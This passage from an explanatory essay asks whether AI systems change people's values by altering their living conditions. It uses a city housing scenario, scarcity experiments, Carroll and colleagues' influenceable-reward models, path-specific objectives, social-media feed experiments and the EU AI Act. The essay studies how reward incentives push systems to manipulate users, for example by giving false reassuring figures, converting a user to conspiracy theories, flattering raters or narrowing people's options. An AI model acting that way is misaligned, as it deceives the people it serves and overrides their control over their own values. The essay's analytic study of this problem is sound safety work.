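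tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, found a simpler explanation. The first shot on each level earned 2.81 points on average, but rich players' fifteenth earned only 0.69, because few targets were left. Poor players scored more per shot because they never reached those late shots. In a large repeat of the experiment, the two groups did about equally well on their first three shots. Poor players also ran out of shots with targets still standing far more often, so they had the option to borrow on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When rich players had the option they always took it, while poor players took it 69% of the time.

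It would be easy to make a similar mistake in the city. An insecure resident may oppose admission because she has no savings and would lose more if rents rose, so her c is larger. Someone who overlooked this might conclude that fear had distorted her judgement, when she was only responding to a worse situation.

Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, asked 479 adults in two poor regions of rural China to imagine unexpected expenses. Some imagined having to come up with large sums, such as 20,000 yuan within a week, and others much smaller ones, such as 1,000. In Yunnan, people who imagined the larger sums scored 54.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 61.5% for the others. In Shaanxi, where average income was less than half of Yunnan's, the larger sums worried people as intended but didn't lower their scores. The effect of worry evidently depends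 on something besides how poor people are.

The larger sums also made people in Yunnan more cautious about hypothetical vaccines. The share who chose the one with the lowest risk of side effects rose from 64.6% to 82.1%. This might have been clouded judgement, or a sensible preference in people who had just been thinking about bills they couldn't pay.

None of these experiments measured how much people care about strangers. Even if security improved reasoning, comfort could separately raise w at the same time. A holiday may help someone think clearly and also make him spend freely, but his clearer thinking doesn't show that the spending is wise.

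The city could look for a distortion by giving secure and insecure residents the same facts. Suppose insecure residents believe that newcomers commit half the city's burglaries, and their w rises when they learn that the true share is a twentieth. Fear had then been lowering their w through a false belief. But if the two groups still differed after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments, we would know only that security and insecurity lead to different weights, not whether safety had removed a distortion or replaced one cause with another.

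### What danger can teach

Comfort may also keep people from noticing relevant reasons. A resident with a secure job and no mortgage may favour admission partly because she has never had to wonder who would help her in a crisis. Her neighbour lost his job in the last recession, and the family downstairs fed his children for a month. He now thinks he owes the people around him more than he owes strangers. Arguably, he learned of a real obligation through hardship, and she is complacent rather than clear-sighted.

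A few studies suggest that hardship can sharpen judgement, at least about money. In a new version of the blueberry game, tho Pesch and colleagues let players use shots to buy insurance. Poor players bought worthwhile policies about as often as rich players did, but bought overpriced ones less often. The researchers also cite evidence that just before payday, people are more likely to notice something unexpected, such as a gorilla appearing in a video. In 2015, Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan reported that scarcity makes people less susceptible to how a choice is framed. FORRT's entry *Scarcity Frames Value* lists one failed and one successful replication of that study.

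Still, hardship doesn't always lead people to favour their own. Someone who has been evicted may understand better than a comfortable homeowner what it means for a family to be turned away. Deliberately created hardship can also mislead people. In variant D, the late payments are evidence about city hall, so residents who blame newcomers have learned something false. But if neighbours helped each other through the shortage, their obligations to one another would be real even though officials had caused the shortage.

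The third baseline therefore gives us good reason to distrust attitudes that people form when they are panicked, exhausted or misinformed. But it doesn't establish how secure people should be when they decide how much strangers matter.

### Conditions people would choose

The fourth baseline doesn't require officials to decide who is thinking clearly. It also seems to favour A over D without taking sides on admission, since its opponents want reliable payments too.

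But people usually choose security for its own sake, without considering what it will do to their judgement. A student who rents a room above a bar because she likes company hasn't chosen the best place to think about her coursework. Some residents might choose their surroundings to protect the opinions they already have, by moving to a street where everyone votes as they do. Present conditions also affect the choice. A frightened tenant may want a gated building now and an open street after five safe years, and we would need another baseline to decide which preference to follow. A city also can't give each household its own crime rate. The fact that residents would choose security is a good reason to provide it, but it doesn't show that the attitudes that follow are correct.

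### Can leaving attitudes alone be wrong?

None of the baselines settles what w should be, and telling the system to avoid changing w at all may not be a safe default. Nora Ammann argues, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and elsewhere, that preventing legitimate value change is also wrong.

Ammann regards a society as authoritarian if it systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from pursuits that might change what they value, because this denies them a say in who they become. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they need room to change their minds. In one example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it considers only his current values, he may never discover an activity he would have learned to love, even though nobody has forbidden him anything.

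People often can't tell which of their values are the deepest, so a system that protected whatever they cared about today could easily preserve a mistake. This is a problem even if, as someone could object, people don't want their deepest values to change and welcome changes only in how to pursue them.

Suppose the city's system could pay claims in two days instead of three weeks at almost no cost, but officials keep the delay because faster payments might make residents more tolerant. Although they call this staying neutral, they are choosing the speed of payments for its effect on attitudes, as the officials in variant B do. A resident who would have joined a community garden to meet newcomers instead spends her evenings pleading with her landlord. The delay therefore blocks a change that she would have directed herself, which is the kind of change Ammann wants to protect.

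Her argument is less help to a resident whose w would have drifted upward as she grew more secure, because the resident wouldn't have been directing the change. That resident can make the simpler complaint that the city left her worrying about the rent for three weeks when it could easily have paid her.

A city may pay benefits slowly because it can't afford to pay faster or needs the time to check for fraud. Those reasons don't depend on what residents think of newcomers, so not every city with slow benefits is wrongly blocking value change.

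### Relieving threat and creating it

The symmetry argument is about attitudes, so it doesn't show that relieving a threat and creating one are equally acceptable. We can test whether the difference between them depends on favouring tolerance by reversing the effects. Suppose security made residents less accepting, and hardship made them more accepting because they shared it with newcomers. Variant A would still give people incomes and homes they could rely on. A city that paid benefits late to build solidarity with newcomers would still be wronging its residents, and many supporters of admission would surely agree.

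This is because people have reasons to want security that don't depend on their view of newcomers. Security also leaves them better able to act on whatever view they hold. A resident with savings and a long lease has time to campaign against admission and can afford to move if she loses. A resident who fears eviction has less time and money for either. That would be true even if scarcity had no effect on reasoning. But the asymmetry doesn't excuse the secret aim in variant B.

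Telling relief from threat also requires a baseline. The city might extend leases from three years to ten during a recession and later return to three. Whether that return creates a threat or only ends a period of relief depends on what tenants were entitled to expect. People can dispute that too, but those who disagree about how much strangers matter can still agree on what a lease promised. Revealing a danger is different from creating one, since a city that publishes an accurate flood map may frighten people without making them less safe.

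In variant A, the city may provide security openly, and nobody can dismiss the resulting tolerance just because security caused it. But supporters of that tolerance can't cite the security as proof that they are right. In variant D, the officials act wrongly, but that doesn't make the residents' hostility mistaken. A tenant on a short lease may have more to lose if newcomers push up rents, so her opposition may be reasonable given the position the city has put her in. If a referendum on admission were due while D was under way, the city should pay residents what it owes them, whether or not anyone changes their mind, and postpone the vote instead of discounting the votes of frightened people.

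## Why would an AI system change people's conditions, and what has been observed?

An AI system can have an incentive to change people's values even if nobody gave it that aim. If developers reward a system for satisfying people, it can score well by meeting their existing wants or by changing those wants to fit what it already provides. One way to change what people want is to change their circumstances.

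Suppose the city council has already decided to admit newcomers, and the housing system is rewarded for how content each resident is with that decision. In the earlier model, a resident's contentment is w × b − p × c, the weighted benefit to newcomers minus her own expected loss. It starts at −3, and several actions would raise it to +1.

| What the system does | w × b − p × c | Contentment |
|---|---|---|
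| Nothing | 5 − 8 | −3 |
| Insures her, which cuts her possible loss c from 40 to 20 | 5 − 4 | +1 |
| Shows her false figures, so that she thinks the chance of harm p is 0.1 | 5 − 4 | +1 |
| Raises the weight w she gives to outsiders from 0.5 to 0.9 | 9 − 8 | +1 |

A system earns the same reward whether it offers insurance, gives false figures or changes people's values, so training favours whichever is cheapest. Insurance costs the city money, while false figures cost almost nothing until somebody checks them. Narrowing people's options can also increase reward. For example, a system rewarded for receiving few complaints would score higher if tenants on short leases stopped wanting a settled home and so stopped asking for one.

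### A model in which values can change

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon. The reward function represents what people want and does not change.

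Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" θ that the person could be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the transition function. It gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after the system takes action a.
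- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a reward function for each θ, so people in different cognitive states can score the same event differently.

A person's cognitive state includes everything that affects how they evaluate events, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. In the city, a resident's w and her estimate of p would both belong to θ, while the loss she could actually face, c, would belong to s. Carroll and colleagues think treating beliefs separately would be better, but they doubt that current methods of learning rewards from human feedback can reliably distinguish a changed belief from a changed preference.

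### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he keeps or returns to his original outlook. He scores the two actions as follows.

| Action | Score by Bob's original values | Score by his altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
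| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Before Bob became a conspiracy theorist, he would never have wanted to see this material, even if he would come to believe it, but as a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see it, even if he would stop believing it. No policy is best by both sets of values, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

One way for the system to choose its actions is to score each step by the values Bob has at that step, which is called real-time reward. Recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time do roughly this, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so the system does best by converting him. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0.

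Even if these numbers are right, adding them up to conclude that Bob is better off converted assumes that 100 points mean the same to him before and after his conversion. The original Bob can't block the influence by exaggerating, either. If he changed his −100 to −1,000, the altered Bob could raise his +100 in response, and there is no obvious point at which they should stop.

Pettigrew's method of averaging a person's earlier and later values doesn't clearly protect Bob either. With equal weights, a step of conspiracy theories scores 0, compared with −45 for a step of doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher only if Bob's original values get more than about 65% of the weight.

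### Locking in the values people start with

Developers could instead score every step by the values Bob had at the start. This works well if he starts with his original outlook, because three steps of doing nothing score 30 and three steps of conspiracy theories score −300.

But suppose the developers don't ask Bob what he wants until he has become a conspiracy theorist. By the values he then holds, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300. If he later lost his belief by chance, the system would score highest by converting him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob again may not help, because he will keep saying he wants to see the material as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

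Something similar could happen when developers build a model of a user's preferences and then train a system to satisfy the preferences in that model as fully as possible. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. It then encourages those patterns, although he might otherwise have questioned them.

Scoring by initial values can also push people away from those values. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would lose 10 points a step by the values he would then have.

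Changing people's conditions can also cause lock-in. Suppose the city's system learned tenants' preferences during a year of burglaries, when most of them asked for gated blocks. If it kept building gated blocks for the next ten years, tenants would seldom meet newcomers, and few would encounter anything that might change their minds.

### Eight ways to decide whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. The table shows what the system would recommend under each objective over three steps if Bob starts with his original outlook.

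| Objective | Which values score the result | Choice for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Convert him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Convert him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Do nothing | Can lock values in, or push people like Derek away from them |
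| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Can't improve on how values would have developed anyway, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, which must develop as they would have without the system | Do nothing | Leaves the system little it may do |
| Myopic reward | Current values, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
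| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Designers have to decide which values are right |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Do nothing | Often allows nothing except doing nothing |

Final reward, which scores outcomes by the values Bob ends up with, leaves the system most free to change him. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100, while leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots in which people compare finished answers. An answer that flatters the rater or hides its own faults may win the comparison because it influenced the rater's judgement.

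ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be made better under some of those values without becoming worse under others. This guarantees that no version of the person is harmed by their own standards, but an objection from just one version can rule out almost anything, including much of what a teacher or therapist does.

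In the city, ParetoUD might be less restrictive. Halving a resident's possible loss is worth 4 points to her whether her w is 0.5 or 0.9, so both versions of her would accept the insurance. They would also accept it in variant B, where the officials' aim is secret. A resident might well object to having her values changed, but a DR-MDP lets people score events directly and changes in their values only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

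Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either lead to undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. They show this only for these eight objectives, using small examples built to expose their weaknesses. But the objectives fail even though the examples assume that designers know exactly how a person's values will change, which real designers won't, so the problem doesn't come from a lack of data.

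### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either urge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be urged, but if the trainer urges her anyway, she feels energetic and is glad it did. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with the trainer's urging in place of the conspiracy theories.

Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would accept a trainer that got Diana to exercise, though some would find it paternalistic. If the right answers differ, no objective based only on the mathematics can give both. One could reply that the model omits what distinguishes the cases, such as the fact that the theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their examples are incomplete, but doubt that designers could record every morally relevant fact for a system that works in many areas of life.

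The mathematics is just as silent on whether influence works through conditions. By the rules of probability, the transition function can always be written as a product:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = P(s′ | s, θ, a) × P(θ′ | s′, s, θ, a)

The first factor is how likely the action is to produce a particular state of the world, s′. The second is how likely the person then is to end up in a particular cognitive state, θ′. If the action affects θ′ even when s′ is held fixed, some of the influence is direct. If it affects θ′ only by changing s′, all of the influence comes from the change in the world.

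Suppose a persuasive message and a longer lease each have a 60% chance of raising a resident's w. If they cost the same and earn the same reward, the system has no reason to prefer either. The path doesn't determine which is legitimate either, because the direct path includes both honest arguments and lies, and the path through the world includes both reliable payments and deliberately late ones. The memo that distinguishes variant B from variant A doesn't appear in the formula.

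Carroll and colleagues describe one case of influence through conditions, based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. The person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Let θ be how much they like handling onions, from 0 to 1. Each onion they deliver moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. They get θ points of enjoyment per onion and 1 − θ per plate, in addition to the game's score.

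Someone who cares only about plates can enjoy at most 1 point per soup, while someone who cares only about onions can enjoy 3. A robot rewarded for the person's real-time enjoyment therefore has an incentive to block the plates. The person wants a good score, so they start carrying onions, and over three onions θ rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The robot hasn't argued for onions or given any false information about them.

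A robot that served the person's initial values would do the opposite. It might stop someone who liked plates from picking up an onion, even when doing so would help the soup, so that they never found out they could enjoy it. Both robots control what the person comes to like by controlling what they can do. These scenarios were worked out from the model, not observed in trained robots.

### How far ahead the system looks

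People's attitudes usually change slowly, if at all, after their conditions change, so one precaution would be to reward the system only for short-term results. A housing system rewarded only for results within one month couldn't learn a strategy that took five years to work.

A short horizon also leaves less time to make up the reward lost by influencing someone. Converting Bob earns 110 points less than doing nothing at the first step and 90 points more at each later step, so it takes two more steps to come out ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a single action changes the person permanently. If the average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to make the change once its horizon is long enough.

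But a short horizon can hide the later harms of influence. Misleading headlines get clicks today and make readers distrust the site next month, but a system that optimizes only for today's clicks isn't penalized for that distrust. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. In the city, a system with a one-month horizon might gain nothing from using leases to change attitudes, but it would overvalue false reassurance, because residents would take more than a month to discover the truth.

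### Removing the incentive

Designers can also let a system plan far ahead without rewarding it for changing people's values. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs and preferences, where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate action can easily do damage. Telling a system which political beliefs people should have may be impossible or wrong, but designers can still remove its incentive to change them.

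To do this, designers first choose a default course of action and forecast how people's values would develop under it. They then score every other action by combining its real effects on the rest of the world with those forecast values. The forecast can come from simulating a policy the designers trust, applying a general rule about how values drift, or assuming that values stay as they are.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it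 takes the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues remove two causal links from the calculation, one from the system's actions to people's values and one from the rest of the world to those values. Removing the second matters for influence through conditions. If they had removed only the first, a housing system would have had no incentive to talk residents into tolerance, but it could still have gained by using their leases to make them more tolerant.

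Suppose insurance halves a resident's possible loss and also raises her w from 0.5 to 0.9. Her contentment rises by 8 points, from −3 to 5. A path-specific objective would keep w at 0.5 and credit the system with only the 4 points that come from her smaller loss. The system would still insure her if that cost less than 4, but it wouldn't spend more to change her mind. This is close to the difference between variants A and B, in which the city provides the same security with and without aiming to change attitudes.

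The designers must also decide whether to treat her beliefs as delicate. If they hold only her values fixed, the system still earns 4 points for giving her false figures about the danger. If they also hold her beliefs fixed, the system is no longer rewarded for changing them, whether with false figures or with true and useful information.

The method still allows side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, assuming that users grew more interested in whatever they saw. All three ways of making the forecast slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly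 robust because many things already influence people, but this is less reassuring where one system controls both a person's home and income.

The forecast is another weak point because, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal how much of an action's effect on the reward comes through its effect on people's values. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide what would have happened by default, which raises the same problems as judging attitudes against those in a city without the AI system.

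### Limiting how values may change

Kanwal and Tran would limit how a system may influence people's preferences. In their proposal, which they call Constructive Alignment, a system estimates what would make a person's life go well and pursues it within five constraints:

- It should not increase conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should not, looking back at the end, prefer that things had gone differently.
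- The person's preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- The person's factual errors should not grow.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The third constraint, which has the most developed formula, measures the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline at each moment, and caps both that gap and its sum over time. Kanwal and Tran intend the first cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. Suppose the baseline keeps w at 0.5, the cap is 0.1, and w rises by 0.04 a year under the system. The gap is 0.08 after two years and 0.12 after three, so even this slow drift exceeds the cap.

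In the city, the constraint on factual errors would rule out variant C, where the system gives residents false reassurance. The constraint on keeping options open would count against the short leases in variant D and the conditional benefits in variant E. Variant B would be harder to exclude because its residents are safer, correctly informed and probably content when they look back, though the system may have helped produce that contentment. B would break the third constraint if residents' values moved too far from the baseline, but so would A. None of the five constraints concerns secrecy or who had the authority to change people's values.

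Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch for others to develop, leaving the baseline and the numerical limits open. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence, and suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education. A system that serves a whole city raises another problem because residents influence one another. Insuring one household may change its neighbours' views, so limits that treat each person separately could miss much of the effect.

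### Learning values from people the system has already changed

Developers update AI systems using new feedback from users. If a system has already changed those users' conditions, some of the feedback that developers treat as evidence of what people want is a result of the system's own influence.

Suppose 800 of the city's tenants want a long lease, and the system aims to satisfy three quarters of them. It grants 600 long leases and refuses the other 200 people, half of whom then stop wanting one. In the next survey, 700 tenants want a long lease, so 525 leases are enough to meet the target. Half of the people refused this time also stop wanting one, which leaves about 612 who do, and 459 leases are enough. Without anyone intending it, and even if every survey is accurate, the city can report the same satisfaction rate each year although the number of long leases has fallen by almost a quarter.

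The loop can also produce changes that many people would welcome. If secure residents become more accepting of newcomers, the next round of feedback will favour more open housing, which may lead to more contact and greater acceptance. But that feedback wouldn't be independent evidence that the policy was right, just as the tenants' lowered hopes aren't evidence that they don't need long leases. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues more generally that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare.

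Developers could keep feedback from before the system arrived as a point of comparison, but relying on it alone risks the lock-in described above. They could also survey people the system doesn't serve and record refused requests as well as satisfied ones. In the example, a record of the first 200 refusals would show that demand fell after a shortage, but not whether the tenants who stopped asking had given up or had found that a short lease suited them.

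### Experiments with feeds and networks

Social media feeds provide the most direct experimental evidence about surroundings that software arranges. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers installed a browser extension that changed their "For You" feed, which X's recommendation system compiles. Each time the feed loaded, the extension intercepted a batch of 35 posts. A text classifier identified the political ones, and the researchers' software reordered them according to the participant's experimental group before the feed appeared.

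Researchers changed people's affective polarization, meaning their dislike of the other party relative to their own, by changing how prominently hostile partisan posts appeared in their feeds. The participants used their real accounts, so the result is more relevant to ordinary life than a laboratory result would be. But the researchers could place survey questions in the feed, and an answer someone gives while scrolling may reflect a passing mood as much as a settled attitude.

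*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit that tested five ranking algorithms against a control group. The extension it used could add posts as well as reorder them. The researchers assigned a seventh of the participants to each algorithm and two sevenths to the control group for the whole experiment. The main finding is that reranking can reduce polarization without making people use the platforms less. If the result holds up, companies would have less commercial excuse for divisive feeds.

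Many participants dropped out, however. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, 9,386 (55%) kept it for at least a week and 5,294 (31%) still had it on 10 January 2025. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if, for example, people who enjoy political fights are quicker to abandon a calmer feed. The researchers could still record the behaviour of many people who kept the extension but skipped the final survey, which helps answer questions about use more than questions about attitudes.

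An earlier experiment removed the feed altogether. Kanwal and Tran report that people randomly assigned to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarized and said they felt better. Deactivation changed the information people received, but it also freed time and altered how they kept in touch with friends. The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

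All three experiments mainly changed what people saw. They did not change anyone's income, home or safety. Someone who reads fewer hostile posts may come to think the other party's supporters are less dangerous, which would be a fall in p, or may simply be less angry. Neither change would show that they now give more weight to those supporters' interests.

Experiments on networks come closer to changing people's surroundings. In one that Kanwal and Tran describe, researchers placed simple software agents in a network of people. The agents only encouraged cooperation between selected pairs, but this changed who interacted with whom, and cooperation rose across the network. This suggests that software can change how a group behaves by rearranging its relationships, without trying to persuade everyone in it.

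Cooperation could rise in this way without anyone becoming more cooperative. Suppose people cooperate 90% of the time with reliable partners and 20% of the time with unreliable ones. If the share of reliable partners goes from 50% to 80%, their overall cooperation rate rises from 55% to 76%, even though they treat each kind of partner as before. To tell whether people's values had changed, researchers would have to take them out of the rearranged network and see how they treated strangers.

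The feed experiments show that an arrangement can influence people, but not that a system has learned to use it, because researchers designed the changes. Carroll and colleagues point to clickbait and to chatbots that flatter their users as signs that real systems respond to incentives to influence people. But they say it is still an open question whether recommender systems have discovered harmful strategies that take a long time to work.

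None of these studies tests what happens in the city, where an AI system changes people's security and options. The cash experiments changed security without an AI system, and the feed experiments changed information but not security. A city could test this by introducing faster payments in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods a few years before others, then asking residents in both whether they would admit newcomers given a fixed chance and size of harm. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. They would need more because neighbours tend to resemble each other. They would also have to tell residents that they were studying attitudes, since a secret experiment would repeat much of what is wrong with variant B.

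## Do current rules for AI cover influence through conditions?

An EU city that ran variant B, giving residents real security with a secret aim, would probably not break the EU's ban on manipulative AI. Lawmakers and AI developers have mostly written rules about what a system shows or tells people. The main exceptions are rules on who gets benefits and on how much power an AI system may help someone acquire.

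### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that have been unlawful since February 2025. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Point (a) concerns manipulation, and point (b) concerns the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. In July 2026, the EU added two unrelated practices to the article, which cover AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

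*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the fullest official reading of point (a). The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities must assess each case separately. The ban applies only if an AI system uses a prohibited technique, the technique materially distorts behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

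**Technique.** The Act refers to "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Variant C is plainly deceptive because its reassuring figures are false. B and D are harder to classify. The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. In this description, the technique exploits a person's situation rather than changing it. The Commission's examples, none of which involves a lease or a payment, are images flashed too quickly to notice, background audio that makes people anxious, tailored messages and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice.

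A determined regulator could still try to apply the rules to variant B. The Commission counts a technique as subliminal if people remain unaware of how it affects the way they form values and opinions, and residents whose payments arrive on time could be unaware of this. But residents in variant A could be just as unaware, even though nothing there is secret.

**Distortion of behaviour.** The rule applies only if residents make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, such as voting to admit newcomers or refusing to rent them a room, and don't just change their attitudes. The effect must also be substantial, and authorities normally judge this by the average member of the targeted group. In the earlier example, the officials reversed a referendum by changing the minds of 8,000 voters out of 400,000. The average resident voted as she would have anyway, so the effect might not count as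 substantial even though it decided the result. However, the Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised, which would make it easier to act against a system that adjusted each household's lease.

**Impaired decision.** According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing one's options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Residents in B and D don't know how the system may affect their behaviour. Neither do residents in F, where the shift in attitudes is an unforeseen side effect, so this part of the test can't be used to distinguish a secret aim from an accident.

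**Significant harm.** The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it may fall on someone other than the person influenced, but it must result from the distorted behaviour. If late payments in D get a tenant evicted, her serious financial harm comes from the missing money, not from anything she was manipulated into doing. An authority would have a better case if she became hostile and turned away a newcomer who then had nowhere to live. In C, a resident might let her insurance lapse because she trusted the figures, and then lose her home along with her job. In B, residents are better off than before, and having one's values changed without consent isn't on the Commission's list of harms.

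The verdicts below are this reference's own.

| Element of point (a) | B: security with a secret aim | C: false safety | D: deliberate insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Doubtful | Yes | Arguable |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Only if residents act differently, and the effect is large | Likely if they rely on the figures | Only if residents act differently, and the effect is large |
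| Impaired decision | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Significant harm from the behaviour | Unlikely | Depends on what they risk | Possible, mainly to newcomers |
| Banned? | Probably not | In serious cases | Uncertain |

Officials couldn't avoid the ban just by saying that nobody meant to manipulate anyone, because the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without any human wanting it to. But a system falls outside the ban if its manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. Variant F would probably qualify for this exception.

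### Vulnerable people and social scores

Point (b) of Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, even if they use no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. *Recital 29*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, gives people living in extreme poverty as an example, so many of the city's benefit claimants might qualify. But the provision seems written for cases where somebody takes advantage of an existing vulnerability, and in D the city creates the vulnerability itself. A court might well decide that creating a vulnerability and then exploiting it is no better than exploiting an existing one, but it would still have to find distorted behaviour and significant harm.

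The recital also mentions distortion caused by factors outside the AI system that its provider or deployer (the organisation using it) could not control or foresee. This passage would not excuse the officials in D, because their own system sets the payments and leases.

Variant E, where residents lose benefits unless they show the right attitudes, comes under a different prohibition, the ban on social scoring in point (c) of Article 5. This applies when an AI system evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and they are then treated badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Cutting someone's housing benefit because she spoke coldly about newcomers fits this well. The European Commission confirms that the ban covers systems deciding who is entitled to public assistance if they involve unacceptable social scoring. A personalised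 form of B, which gave longer leases to tenants predicted to become more tolerant, might also be banned, but giving everyone the same security would not be, because it involves no scoring.

The social scoring ban therefore applies to material conditions, but it protects people from unfair treatment and would apply even if nobody's attitudes changed.

The Act also classifies benefit systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, human oversight and, in some cases, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. An assessor could ask how the system affects residents' attitudes, but the duties don't specifically require it. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027. The bans already in force are largely untested. About a year after they took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority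 had announced any enforcement action under them.

### Would it help to protect preferences?

While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed that it should also prohibit systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. They pointed out that a system may change what someone wants long before the change affects what she does. A child in the city might come to distrust newcomers at ten and first vote on admitting them at eighteen. A regulator looking for distorted behaviour would find nothing for eight years, and might then struggle to connect the vote with the late payments.

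Lawmakers kept the word "behaviour" in the final text. Changing it would have removed one obstacle to applying the ban to B, but it would still have been unclear whether the technique and the harm qualified. Regulators would also have needed a baseline for judging whether preferences had been "distorted", and several are possible. Franklin and colleagues define preferences broadly enough to include any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike a thing. Most advertising aims to produce such processes, so the ban's reach would have depended almost entirely on how regulators interpreted "materially".

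Two of their other suggestions apply more directly to the city. They would treat it as deception when a system obscured its goals so that users thought it shared theirs, which nearly describes B. But they would still require that significant harm be likely.

They also borrow a test under which an AI system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and gains from it. A system rewarded for filling vacancies, with no data on what residents think, would not count as aiming to change their attitudes, however much those attitudes shifted. A system rewarded for residents' contentment with the council's decision to admit newcomers could count, even if no official had wanted to change anyone's mind.

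### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

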